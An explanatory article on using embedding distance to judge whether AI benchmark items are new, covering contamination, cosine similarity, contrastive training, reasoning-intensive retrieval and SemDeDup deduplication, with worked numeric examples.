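# Embedding distance as a measure of novelty in AI evaluation

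## What it means for a test item to be new

Embedding distance estimates how different two texts or images are. A trained model converts each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives nearby embeddings to items it treats as similar. People who test AI systems use the distance between embeddings to decide whether a test question is new to the model being tested, meaning that its training data contained nothing equivalent to the question.

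Engineers use embedding distance to remove near-duplicates from training sets (deduplication) and to search training data for test questions (decontamination). Researchers use it to build test sets that differ in kind from the training data (out-of-distribution splits), to check that safety tests are separate from safety training, and to score how original a model's ideas are. They often assume, without arguing for it, that an item far away in embedding space is new. Not all developers rely on this assumption, though. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reviews the decontamination procedures that developers disclosed for nine models, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Every method that a developer named matches strings of characters or words. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentions a check on meaning, and it gives no details.

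### Why a score needs new items

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Its score is useful mainly because it should predict how a model will do on other questions of the same kind, and that prediction fails if the model has already seen the test questions. A program that stores 500 questions with their answers will score 100% on those 500 and get any other question wrong. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other with prior access to the answer key. AI models pose a further problem, because outsiders usually cannot inspect what they were trained on.

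SWE-bench Verified, a recent case, consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, and a model has to write the code change that resolves each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. Google's model did so when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. The test shows that the models had been exposed to it but doesn't measure how many points that exposure added to their scores.

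A model may have seen text that helps it with a test item without having seen the item itself. In one of OpenAI's examples, the hidden checks for a task required a parameter named "edit_only", which the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that this parameter was added to Django, a web framework, around version 4.1, and OpenAI traced that knowledge to Django's release notes. Keeping a test set private prevents only exposure to the items themselves. Angulo and colleagues list four other routes. A model can learn from the source document behind an item, as in this example, from the later event that settled the answer, or from the general pattern that the items follow, and it can also find the answer during the test, for instance by searching the web.

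### A ladder of overlap

"Seen" and "new" are therefore the two ends of a scale. A pair of exercises shows what lies between them.

One exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, is to find the largest difference between the count of 0s and the count of 1s in any substring (unbroken stretch of characters) of a binary string. In the published training data of Olmo 3, a language model, Spiesberger and colleagues found an exercise whose task is to find the largest sum of any contiguous subarray (unbroken stretch of a list of numbers). The two texts have few words in common, but the same method solves both. If each 0 is replaced with +1 and each 1 with −1, the surplus of zeros in a substring equals the sum of the corresponding numbers. Kadane's algorithm finds the largest such sum by adding the numbers in order, resetting the running total to zero whenever it drops below zero, and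 recording the highest total reached. For example, the string 100100 becomes −1, +1, +1, −1, +1, +1, and the running totals are 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, so the answer is 3, from the substring 00100. The published solutions to both exercises are versions of this algorithm.

Replacing "substring" with "subsequence" in the MBPP exercise changes the solution, though almost all the words stay the same. A subsequence may skip characters, so the best choice is to keep every 0 and drop every 1. The answer is then the number of zeros, which is 4 for 100100. A model that has learned to count zeros has learned nothing about the original. The two problems are easy to confuse. The training exercise from Olmo's data gives 11 as the answer for the list 2, 4, −3, 5, which is correct only if one may skip the −3. The best unbroken stretch sums to 8.

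The table places possible training items by how they overlap with the MBPP exercise.

| Kind of overlap | A training item of that kind |
|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | The exercise, word for word |
| Paraphrase | "How far can zeros outnumber ones in one unbroken piece of a binary string?" |
| Translation | The exercise in Chinese, or its solution in Java |
| Same solution, different problem statement | Largest sum of a contiguous subarray |
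| Same style or domain | The "subsequence" version, or another short exercise on binary strings |
| Same skill | Any exercise in writing a correct Python function |

The items are ordered by how much a model could carry over from each one to the test item. Shared wording does not fall steadily along this order. The "subsequence" version ranks below the subarray exercise, although its text is nearly a copy of the test item's. Surface overlap is shared wording, topic, format or style. Conceptual overlap is shared content that makes learning one item help with solving the other, however the two are worded. Spiesberger and colleagues use a strict form of conceptual overlap. They count a training item as a semantic duplicate, meaning an equivalent of the test item in different words, if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. By that rule, the subarray exercise is a duplicate and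 the "subsequence" version is not.

Other researchers have built test sets that separate similarity in wording from similarity in solution. *AlgoSimBench*, by Li and Mooney (2025), has 402 multiple-choice questions about competitive programming. Each question gives a problem and four options, one of which can be solved with a similar algorithm, while the other three are worded similarly but need different algorithms. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) edits existing mathematics problems. Its simple edits mostly change numbers and keep the method intact, while its hard edits make the original shortcut fail, for example by making a number so large that trying every case is no longer feasible. *AlgoBench* (2026) generates variants of known programming problems and accepts one only if the old solution fails on it, either by giving a wrong answer or by running out of time or memory. A separate filter removes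 variants whose text is too close to the original.

To measure how common each kind of overlap is, Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort 2,350 pairs of test and training items that they had already confirmed as duplicates. About half of the pairs involved MBPP, and the rest involved problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. The largest group was an identical algorithm under a different problem statement, with 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs. Paraphrases in the same language made up 9.9% and 19.3%, respectively, and translations between human languages made up under 2% on both benchmarks. The sample contains fewer near-copies than it otherwise would because Olmo's developers had already removed text matches. It also leaves out duplicates that are far apart in embedding space, because the researchers searched only the training items closest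 to each test item.

Researchers do not agree on how closely a test item must resemble training data to count as contaminated. A survey, *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), counts reworded items as contamination but notes a continuing debate, because it is hard to tell recall from reasoning once the wording has changed. A shared skill is not contamination, since a coding test presupposes that the model has learned to code. New items that follow a familiar template are harder to classify. Angulo and colleagues decline to set a general threshold for them. They ask the evaluator to choose a set of harmless changes in advance, such as new names and numbers, and to report the score with and without those changes.

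*ConStat* (2024) classifies inflated scores by whether the model's inflated performance persists on other questions. In the worst case, the inflation disappears when the questions are reworded. In a milder case, it survives rewording but not new questions from the same source. In the mildest, it holds across the whole benchmark and disappears only on a different benchmark of the same ability. Embedding distance cannot make these distinctions directly because it compares texts without testing the model.

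### From two texts to a verdict

An evaluator first chooses whether to embed a question alone or together with its answer, and this choice affects every later step. An embedding model then converts the chosen text into a fixed-length list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands long.

To compare two such lists, a and b, most pipelines take the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2+\dots+a_nb_n}{\sqrt{a_1^2+\dots+a_n^2}\;\sqrt{b_1^2+\dots+b_n^2}}$$

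The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides by each list's length as a vector, so only direction counts. A cosine similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Embedding distance is usually 1 minus the cosine similarity.

This can be worked by hand with invented three-number embeddings. Suppose a model gave the MBPP exercise the embedding (2, 1, 2), the "subsequence" version (1, 2, 2) and the subarray exercise (2, −2, 1). Each embedding has length 3, since the squares of its numbers add up to 9. For the MBPP exercise and the "subsequence" version, the top line is 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8, so the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89, and the distance is 0.11. For the MBPP exercise and the subarray exercise, the top line is 2×2 + 1×(−2) + 2×1 = 4, so the similarity is 4/9, or about 0.44,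 and the distance is 0.56.

The pipeline repeats this for every training item and keeps the highest value, which is the test item's nearest-neighbour similarity. Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023), in *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, applied the method to eleven language datasets. They also averaged over the five nearest training items, which makes the result depend less on a single match. One of their test questions was "who heads the executive department of west virginia government". Under a general-purpose embedding, the nearest training question asked who heads the executive branch of the government, with no mention of West Virginia. The two questions are similar but have different answers. Kambhatla and colleagues call their score coarse because it does not distinguish between shared words, a shared topic and similar sentence structure as the source of a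 high value.

Finally, the pipeline applies a cut-off, the similarity above which it declares an overlap. In the invented example, the nearest neighbour is the "subsequence" version, at 0.89. With a cut-off of 0.85, a decontamination pipeline would label the test item an overlap and delete the "subsequence" version from the training data. With a cut-off of 0.90, it would label the test item new and delete nothing. In both cases it would keep the subarray exercise, the only training item from which a model could learn the solution. Real embeddings may not arrange the three texts this way, and how often they do is an empirical question.

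Some definitions of contamination include a similarity cut-off. *DCR* (2025) defines contamination at the level of meaning as a training item and a test item having semantic similarity that reaches a preset threshold. Its example pairs a test sentence that says Donald Trump is the 47th US president with a training sentence that says Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election. A reader can more or less infer one from the other, but they are not equivalent, and a threshold low enough to catch the pair would probably also catch a lot of other election news. String matching requires cut-offs too. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) takes 50-character pieces of a test item and looks for each in the training data. It labels the item "clean" if it finds fewer than 20% of them and "dirty" if it finds at least 80%.

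Embedding distance is appealing mostly for practical reasons. It needs no human reader and takes little compute for the amount of text it covers. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded about 260 gigabytes in roughly two days on eight H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. It also catches some rewording. When they deliberately wrote semantic duplicates, cosine similarity was in most cases better at picking them out than scores based on shared words. They still used cosine similarity only to list candidates, rather than applying a cut-off, and had a language model judge a sample of the pairs, because a high cosine does not imply a shared algorithm.

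### Summaries for a whole test set

Each test item has its own nearest-neighbour similarity, and papers usually summarise these in a few figures. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) report a typical set in *ToolSafe*. They trained a guardrail model, which checks an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out, and wanted to show that their test data did not repeat their training data. One of their sources, Agent Security Bench, covers ten domains. They trained on three, including autonomous driving, and tested on the other seven, including finance and law. They embedded each user request together with its tool descriptions and found the following for that split.

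| Summary | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Highest nearest-neighbour similarity of any test item | 0.856 |
| 99th percentile | 99% of test items fall below this value | 0.839 |
| Mean of maxima | Average nearest-neighbour similarity over all test items | 0.777 |
| Share below 0.90 | Test items whose nearest neighbour is less similar than 0.90 | 100% |
| Share below 0.80 | The same with a lower cut-off | 77.56% |

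Mou and colleagues treat anything below 0.90 as free of leakage, so this split passes by their rule. For comparison, they found a mean of maxima of 0.994 within the training set.

The summaries can disagree. If five items in a 1,000-item test are exact copies of training items, with similarity 1.0, and the other 995 have a nearest neighbour at 0.6, the mean of maxima is 0.602 and the 99th percentile is 0.6, which both look reassuring. The share of items below 0.90 is 99.5%. Only the maximum, 1.0, makes the copies obvious, but it would be the same with one copy or five hundred.

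These figures also depend on which text is embedded. Mou and colleagues compared another training source, AgentAlign, with test items from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents. When they embedded requests and tool descriptions together, 92.62% of the test items fell below 0.80, compared with 40.82% when they embedded the tool descriptions alone. All of the items fell below their chosen cut-off of 0.90 both times, so they counted as new either way. With a cut-off of 0.80, embedding only the tool descriptions would have changed the result from mostly new to mostly overlapping.

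## What an embedding registers and what it misses

A similarity score depends on which properties of a text its embedding reflects. An embedding model learns which properties to reflect by training on pairs of texts that people or web pages have linked. Most linked texts share a topic and some vocabulary, and few share only a method of solution, so embeddings track topic and wording much more reliably than method.

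### Training on pairs of related texts

Developers train most text embedders by contrastive learning. A training example has a query, a text labelled as related to it (the positive) and some texts treated as unrelated (the negatives). Related pairs often come from existing links, such as a question and its answer or a headline and its article. Training adjusts the model until the query is more similar to the positive than to the negatives. A standard loss for a query q is

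$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}+\sum_{d^-}e^{s(q,d^-)/\tau}}$$

where s is cosine similarity, d⁺ is the positive and each d⁻ is a negative. The temperature τ is a small constant that magnifies differences in similarity. The loss is close to zero when the positive is well ahead of every negative.

*Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a temperature of 0.03 for its contrastive baseline. If the positive has a similarity of 0.70 to the query and the only negative has 0.20, the loss at that temperature is about 0.00000006, so the example barely changes the model. With a negative at 0.64, the loss is 0.13, about two million times as large. The model therefore learns almost entirely from negatives that are nearly as similar to the query as the positive is.

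The easiest negatives to obtain are the positives of other queries in the same training batch, and nearly all of them are about something else. A model can keep them far from the query by recognising the topic and a few key words, so they do little to train it on finer distinctions. Developers therefore also look for hard negatives, which resemble the query but aren't relevant to it. These help only with distinctions that the labels contain. To learn that the MBPP exercise on binary strings belongs near the subarray exercise, a model would need training pairs that share an algorithm but have different problem statements, and ordinary web links rarely supply them.

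### Topic and method in one vector

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, put the problem into algebra. They write about social science, where researchers use embedding distance to measure novelty, creativity and bias, but the argument carries over to contamination. Suppose that an embedding e consists of two blocks of numbers. Block c holds the construct, which is what the researcher wants to measure, and block z holds nuisance attributes such as topic, style and length. In a contamination search, c would hold whatever a model needs to learn in order to solve the problem. The cosine similarity of texts i and j is then

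$$\cos(e_i,e_j)=\frac{c_i\cdot c_j+z_i\cdot z_j}{\sqrt{\|c_i\|^2+\|z_i\|^2}\;\sqrt{\|c_j\|^2+\|z_j\|^2}}$$

If z is much longer than c, the z terms dominate both the numerator and the denominator, and a high value mostly means "same topic". The effect is easier to see when both texts have a c block of length C and a z block of length Z. The formula then reduces to a weighted average:

$$\cos(e_i,e_j)=w\cos(c_i,c_j)+(1-w)\cos(z_i,z_j),\qquad w=\frac{C^2}{C^2+Z^2}$$

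If z is three times as long as c, w is 1/(1+9), or 0.1, so the construct accounts for a tenth of the score. The table uses this weight for the two comparisons from the MBPP example. The similarities for each block are invented.

| Pair | Similarity of c | Similarity of z | Cosine if w = 0.1 | Cosine if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same topic, different method (the "subsequence" version) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.475 |
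| Same method, different topic (the subarray exercise) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

When w is 0.1, the harmless item again ranks above the one that teaches the solution. The ranking reverses only when the construct makes up more than about 43% of the squared length. Squared straight-line distance has the same weakness. It adds the squared difference in c to the squared difference in z, so the total doesn't show whether a large distance comes from a new idea or from new jargon.

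The coordinates of a real embedding are not labelled as c or z, and Li and colleagues prove that an unsupervised model cannot separate the two without further assumptions. If the hidden factors behind a text follow an isotropic Gaussian, a distribution that looks the same from every direction, the model fits the data equally well after any rotation of those factors. A single coordinate may therefore be any mixture of c and z. This is a problem for reading one coordinate as "novelty", but less of a problem for cosine similarity, because rotating all the embeddings together leaves every cosine unchanged. Contrastive training also isn't unsupervised in the sense the proof requires. Their weighted average is more relevant here, and the size of w has to be measured for each embedder.

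Li and colleagues tried one such measurement on GoEmotions, a set of short online comments that people labelled by emotion. They computed a gratitude score from sentence embeddings, then tested how well other features predicted it. Length and punctuation explained 2% of its variation, and topic features built from word frequencies explained 78%. Vocabulary therefore accounted for most of the variation, but people express gratitude largely through particular words, so a word like "thanks" is part of what the score should measure as well as a possible confound. Adding the embedding score to the other features still slightly improved prediction of the human labels, raising the area under the curve (1 is a perfect ranking) from 0.966 to 0.983.

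### Small edits that change the meaning

A more direct test changes a text's meaning while leaving its wording almost intact. In *Testing Paraphrase Models on Recognising Sentence Pairs*, Peng, Weir and Weeds (2023) took pairs of true paraphrases and swapped words of the same grammatical type in one sentence of each pair, once, twice and three times. In one example, Bhagat Beni says that Guru Arjan Dev attained enlightenment. The first swap exchanges the two names, the second exchanges "also" and "only", and the third exchanges "Word" and "enlightenment". An embedder that registers meaning should place the original sentence closest to its true paraphrase and further from the scrambled version with each swap.

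The scrambled versions contain exactly the same words as the original, while the true paraphrase does not, so the test deliberately makes similarity in wording conflict with similarity in meaning. Guessing would rank the true paraphrase first in 25% of the groups. Four embedders that Peng and colleagues compared by cosine similarity ranked it first in 28% to 43% of 1,382 groups of Wikipedia sentences, and in 67% to 75% of 63 groups of questions from Quora, a question-and-answer site.

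The Quora result looks better mainly because the true paraphrases there shared 95% of their words, compared with 83% for the Wikipedia pairs. Peng and colleagues translated one question of each true pair into German and back, which cut the shared wording to 60%. They corrected the results by hand where the meaning had changed. The table gives the share of Quora groups in which the true paraphrase came first.

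| Model | Before back-translation | After back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| SimCSE (BERT version) | 71% | 32% |
| SBERT (MiniLM version) | 75% | 29% |
| SBERT (DistilRoBERTa version) | 67% | 5% |
| BERT, trained to judge both sentences together | 70% | 65% |
| RoBERTa, trained the same way | 76% | 73% |

The first three models embed each sentence separately and then compare the embeddings. After back-translation, one of them nearly always rated a scrambled question as closer to the original than a correct rewording. The last two models process both sentences together and lost only a few points, so the text contained the information needed to tell the two apart. The Quora set is small, some triple swaps are nonsense, and all of these models are from 2021 or earlier.

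Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, use an even smaller edit, inserting one word at a random place in a sentence. The word is either an article, such as "the", which should hardly change the meaning, or "not". They measure the cosine similarity between each edited sentence and the original and plot the distribution for each kind of edit, calling the plots Concept Separation Curves. An overlap of 0 means that the embedder separates the two kinds of edit completely, and 1 means that the distributions are identical.

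On 4,738 short Dutch descriptions of job skills, a Dutch version of BERT had an overlap of 0.02. MPNet, a widely used sentence embedder, had 0.98 on the same data and about 0.95 or higher on all six datasets. Sentence length also affected the overlap. For LaBSE, a multilingual embedder, the overlap on English web text was 0.36 for short sentences and 0.56 without the length limit. One "not" has less effect on the vector in longer text, so embedding distance may miss a change to the single condition that a paragraph-long test item depends on.

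But a low overlap in these curves doesn't prove that an embedder registers the change in meaning. TF-IDF, an old method that counts words and gives rare ones more weight, had an overlap of 0.30 on the Dutch skills, far better than MPNet. It doesn't represent negation, and probably separates the edits because "not" is rarer than an article. Many of MPNet's similarities fell near −1 after one word was inserted, which Keuren and colleagues attribute to sensitivity to word position. Sentence embedders seldom give such values for near-identical sentences, so a fault in the set-up is also possible.

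### Texts that share a method

The opposite failure matters more for contamination. The relevant training item may share a line of reasoning with the test item but very little wording. *BRIGHT*, a retrieval benchmark by Su, Yen and colleagues, comes close to testing this. It contains nearly 1,400 real queries for which matching keywords or general meaning is not enough. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes its three parts by what must be retrieved. In one part, the targets are web passages that support answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. In the coding part, they are documentation or solved problems analogous to the query, and in the theorem part, they are theorem statements or solved problems that use the same theorem.

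BRIGHT scores systems with nDCG@10, which gives credit for relevant documents among the first ten results, and more credit the higher they rank. A query with one relevant document scores 100 if that document comes first, 50 if it comes third, 29 if it comes tenth and 0 if it comes later.

An embedder's score on ordinary retrieval tasks is a poor predictor of its score on BRIGHT. *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Embedding-4B, an embedder with four billion parameters, scored 64.1 on a standard set of retrieval tasks and 16.3 on BRIGHT. Liu and colleagues measured 18.7 for the same model on BRIGHT. *GEM* (2026) reports a BRIGHT score of 14.8 for BM25, a formula from the 1990s that ranks documents by shared words.

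The best results in 2026 are much higher, but they come from pipelines rather than from embedding similarity alone. On 13 March 2026, INF-X-Retriever had the top score, 63.4, and an Nvidia system was second with 50.9. The top score in June 2025 had been 40.3. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues, 2026) describes the Nvidia system, which lets a language model search repeatedly, read what the embedder returns and rewrite its query. Without the language model, the same embedder scored 38.3, even though Nvidia had trained it for reasoning tasks. On another benchmark, the paper reports an average of 107 seconds per query with repeated searches, compared with 0.67 seconds for the embedder alone.

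For a contamination search, two of BRIGHT's twelve subsets are more informative than the average. One uses programming exercises from the site LeetCode, and the other uses competition mathematics from the site AoPS. In both, a relevant document can be a different problem with a related solution.

| System | BRIGHT average | LeetCode | AoPS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 14.8 | 24.4 | 6.0 | *GEM* |
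| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 18.7 | 21.2 | 3.7 | Liu and colleagues |
| The same after further training | 30.5 | 13.8 | 3.6 | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained as an embedder | 21.4 | 38.5 | 14.4 | *GEM* |
| ReasonIR-8B, trained for reasoning tasks | 24.4 | 35.0 | 14.7 | *GEM* |

On LeetCode, plain word matching beat Qwen3-Embedding-4B. Liu and colleagues then trained that model further on just under 5,000 queries, using a method that directly rewards good rankings. Its average rose by almost twelve points, but its LeetCode score fell by a third. They suggest that such differences may partly reflect how closely each subset matches the training data. *GEM* trained the embedder in the fourth row with a contrastive loss alone, and it reached 38.5, so contrastive training doesn't rule out better results. The AoPS scores are low for every system in the table. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive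 Retrieval* leaves the coding and theorem subsets out of its benchmark because they depend so much on specialised syntax and formal logic. That is sensible for testing general search engines, but many benchmarks that need decontaminating consist of code and mathematics.

BRIGHT tests ranking, not cut-offs. A top-ten score counts a match ranked below tenth as a miss, but an evaluator who inspects the nearest hundred training items for each test item may still find it. An evaluator who looks only at the highest similarity would miss it.

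### Two mathematical limits

Two theoretical results often come up in arguments against embedding similarity. Both are correct, and both are narrower than they sound.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear models of the kind used in recommender systems. Such a model gives each user and item a vector and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors, which is the numerator of the cosine formula. If a user has the vector (2, 1) and items A and B have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), the model predicts 3 for A and 1 for B, and the two items have a cosine similarity of 0.

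If we multiply the first number of every item vector by 3 and divide the first number of every user vector by 3, the items become (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user becomes (2/3, 1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the similarity of the two items is now (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Rescaling the second number instead would make it −0.8. All three versions of the model make the same predictions, so we can't use the data to choose between these similarity values.

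This freedom to rescale depends on how the developers trained the model. Steck and colleagues compare two common penalties that keep a model's numbers small. One applies only to the product of the user and item matrices, which leaves the scaling free. If the model has as many dimensions as items, one possible scaling gives every pair of different items a similarity of 0. The other penalty applies to the two matrices separately, which fixes the cosines but doesn't guarantee that they are useful.

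The result is a reason not to train a model on dot products and then compare its vectors by cosine. It doesn't show that cosine values from modern text embedders are arbitrary in the same way, because the contrastive loss above contains the cosine itself, and stretching one coordinate would change the loss. Even so, a cosine value such as 0.85 has no fixed meaning across models, so cut-offs depend on the embedder.

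*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller et al., 2025) examines which sets of documents a search can return. In two dimensions, for example, four documents can be points on a circle, and a query can be any direction from the centre. The two documents nearest to the query are always neighbours on the circle, so four of the six possible pairs can be the top two results and the two opposite pairs cannot. No training method can avoid this, because rearranging the points only changes which pairs are lost. A third dimension solves the problem, because four points on a sphere can all be neighbours of one another.

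More generally, relevance can be recorded in a table with a row for each query and a column for each document, with +1 where the document is relevant and −1 where it is not. The number of dimensions needed to rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one for each query is within one of the table's sign rank, which is the lowest rank of any matrix whose entries have the same signs as the table's. For any fixed number of dimensions, some tables need more.

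Weller and colleagues also built a simple dataset, LIMIT, to test this. Its documents list things that people like, and its queries ask who likes a particular thing. Two documents answer each query, and the queries cover nearly all possible pairs from a group of 46 documents. Leading embedders placed fewer than 20% of the right documents in the top 100 out of 50,000. Dimension alone doesn't explain scores that low, and the embedders evidently hadn't learned to make full use of the dimensions they had. Weller and colleagues also optimised vectors directly, without any text, and extrapolated from the results that about 1,000 dimensions would be enough to return every pair from roughly four million documents.

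An embedding's fixed number of dimensions is less of a problem for detecting contamination than for representing many overlapping groupings. If each test item has one semantic duplicate, two dimensions are enough in principle, since a query placed on any point of a circle has that point as its nearest neighbour. But a programming exercise may belong with one set of problems by algorithm, another by data structure and a third by setting. Vectors of fixed length can't guarantee that a query exists for every combination of these. They may still capture the one grouping an evaluator cares about if training favours it.

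### How far newer methods help

Most of the measured failures come from older embedders. Peng and colleagues and Keuren and colleagues tested none of the current generation, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to the models laboratories would use today. Newer models have been tested on BRIGHT, but general progress in embedders has brought little benefit there. In *Reasoning Quality Matters*, Sentence-T5-XXL, an embedder from 2021, scored 17.4 on BRIGHT, slightly above Qwen3-Embedding-4B. Larger models don't always score higher either. In *Retrieval Grounding Latent Reasoning for Dense Retrieval* (2026), Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 14.0 and the smaller, older E5-Mistral-7B scored 16.5.

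Li and colleagues argue that scale can't solve the problem even in principle, because a perfect encoder would preserve everything in a text, including its topic and style. A better model therefore doesn't automatically isolate the construct being measured. This is true of an encoder designed to preserve the whole text, but developers can also change what an embedder is trained to treat as related. Training aimed at reasoning has brought the clearest gains on BRIGHT, where the Nvidia embedder trained this way scored 38.3. But the lower LeetCode score in Liu and colleagues' experiment shows that improving one kind of conceptual matching can worsen another.

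Many recent embedders also accept an instruction along with the text. An evaluator could ask for problems with the same algorithm and instruct the model to ignore the setting. FollowIR, a benchmark for this ability, changes the instruction for a search and checks whether the ranking moves in the right direction. Its p-MRR score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means no net response. *Retrieval Grounding Latent Reasoning for Dense Retrieval* reports −3.9 for BGE-M3, −1.5 for E5-Mistral-7B and 7.2 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, so the newest of the three responds, but weakly. FollowIR's instructions concern the relevance of news articles, which is easier to judge from the text than whether two problems have the same solution. *GEM* reports that Promptriever, an embedder trained to follow instructions, averaged 20.0 on BRIGHT, well below the models trained for reasoning.

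Another approach changes the text before embedding it. Li and colleagues suggest having a language model extract only the relevant passages, put them in a standard style and replace names with placeholders. They also propose subtracting the score of a neutral rewrite, which keeps the topic but removes the claim to be measured. They do not test these proposals on a full measurement task. BRIGHT offers indirect evidence, because one version of it replaces each query with GPT-4's reasoning about that query. This raised Qwen3-Embedding-4B's score from 18.7 to 22.0 in Liu and colleagues' tests. BM25 gained far more on the leaderboard that Su and colleagues maintain, rising from 14.5 to 27.0, so much of the benefit comes from putting the right words into the query. The reasoning didn't help on LeetCode, where Qwen3-Embedding-4B stayed at 21 and the embedder from *GEM* fell from 38.5 to 36.8.

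When all the texts share one known topic, a researcher can remove it from the vectors. In *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026), D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues did this when comparing ideas from different language models on subjects such as dental hygiene. They embedded the ideas, subtracted the direction that represents the topic, rescaled the results to length 1 and measured cosine distance. If two ideas had the embeddings (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), where the first number represents the shared topic, their cosine similarity would be 0.9. Removing the first number would leave (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a similarity of 0.

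The subtraction clearly removes what it targets, but D'Ambrosio and colleagues don't compare results with and without it in their main analysis, so its contribution to accuracy is unknown. It would be harder to apply to a training corpus with thousands of topics, where the evaluator must first decide which directions count as topic and which as content. The vectors also retain style. D'Ambrosio and colleagues chose not to measure the distance between a small model's first idea and a larger model's refinement of it, because differences between the two models' writing typically dominate the embeddings.

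## Removing near-duplicates from training data

Embeddings can identify duplicates more easily than they can identify a shared method, because repeated items usually have the same topic and wording as well as the same content. Web data contains many repeats, such as the same product photo with different margins, or the same page saved by a crawler in two different years. Training on these repeats wastes computing time and makes a model more likely to memorise them. Engineers remove exact copies first, then texts with nearly the same wording, usually with MinHash, a method that estimates how many short word sequences two documents share. Many now add a third pass with embeddings to find repeats that the first two miss.

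### How SemDeDup works

In *SemDeDup*, Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) set out the four-step procedure that later pipelines copy. They tried it on LAION-440M, a set of 440 million captioned web images, and on parts of C4, a large collection of web text.

1. Embed every item. For images, they used CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, and ignored the captions themselves. For text, they used a small language model, OPT, and took its internal representation of the document's last token.
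2. Sort the embeddings into clusters with k-means, which places k centres among the points and assigns each point to the nearest one. They used 50,000 clusters for LAION and 11,000 for C4.
3. Within each cluster, compute the cosine similarity of every pair, and count a pair as duplicates if it is above the cut-off.
4. From each group of duplicates, keep the item least similar to the cluster's centre and delete the rest.

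Clustering reduces the number of comparisons. Comparing every image in LAION-440M with every other would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ comparisons. With 50,000 clusters of equal size, each image is compared with only about 8,800 others, for a total of roughly 4 × 10¹². The whole procedure took 110 GPU-hours, compared with 11,541 for training CLIP on the full dataset. However, duplicates that fall in different clusters are never compared, so both stay in the dataset.

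Abbas and colleagues chose the cut-off based on how much data they wanted to keep, not on how similar two images must be to count as the same. They ran the comparison on a tenth of the clusters with two trial cut-offs, then interpolated between the results to find the cut-off that would give the target size.

| Cut-off | Share of LAION-440M kept |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 80% |
| 0.97 | 72% |
| 0.93 | 63% |
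| 0.876 | 50% |
| 0.835 | 40% |
| 0.74 | 20% |

Lowering the similarity cut-off deletes items that are less alike. At a cut-off near 1, the deleted images look identical to the human eye. A slightly lower cut-off also removes crops, colour changes and different margins of one source image, which Abbas and colleagues call semantic duplicates. A still lower one removes different photographs of similar things, such as two golden retrievers in two parks, which they call semantically redundant. In C4, strict cut-offs removed template text in which only a place or a name changed, and looser ones removed some of the advertisements for Nike shoes. Semantic duplicates are versions of one source, so their embeddings are much closer together than those of the binary-string and subarray exercises, which share only a solution.

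Models trained on the smaller sets did about as well. CLIP scored 68.7% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, when trained on all of LAION-440M, and 68.3% when trained on half of it for half as many steps. Its average over 24 tasks rose slightly, from 54.1% to 54.6%. Deleting the same amount of data at random hurt performance much more. One cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another contained about 318,000 copies of an "image not found" icon.

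Individual results varied widely around the average. After 37% of the images were removed, accuracy rose by 15 points on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and fell by 6 points on RESISC45, a set of aerial photographs. Gains were smaller on text than on images, partly because C4's makers had already removed repeated three-sentence passages. A model trained on 80% of the C4 sample matched one trained on the 96% that remained after deduplication by wording.

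These results show that the deleted items added little to average performance, which is enough when the goal is to save computing time. An evaluator who uses a deduplication cut-off to decide whether a test item is new also needs each deleted item to have been equivalent to one that stayed, and the results don't show that.

### Deduplication in 2025 and 2026

The procedure is now standard enough that Nvidia includes it in NeMo Curator, a toolkit for preparing training data. Developers mostly change the embedder, the cut-off and the rule for which copy to keep. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a version for video that uses 10,000 clusters and keeps the highest-resolution copy. This version removed about 30% of the training data.

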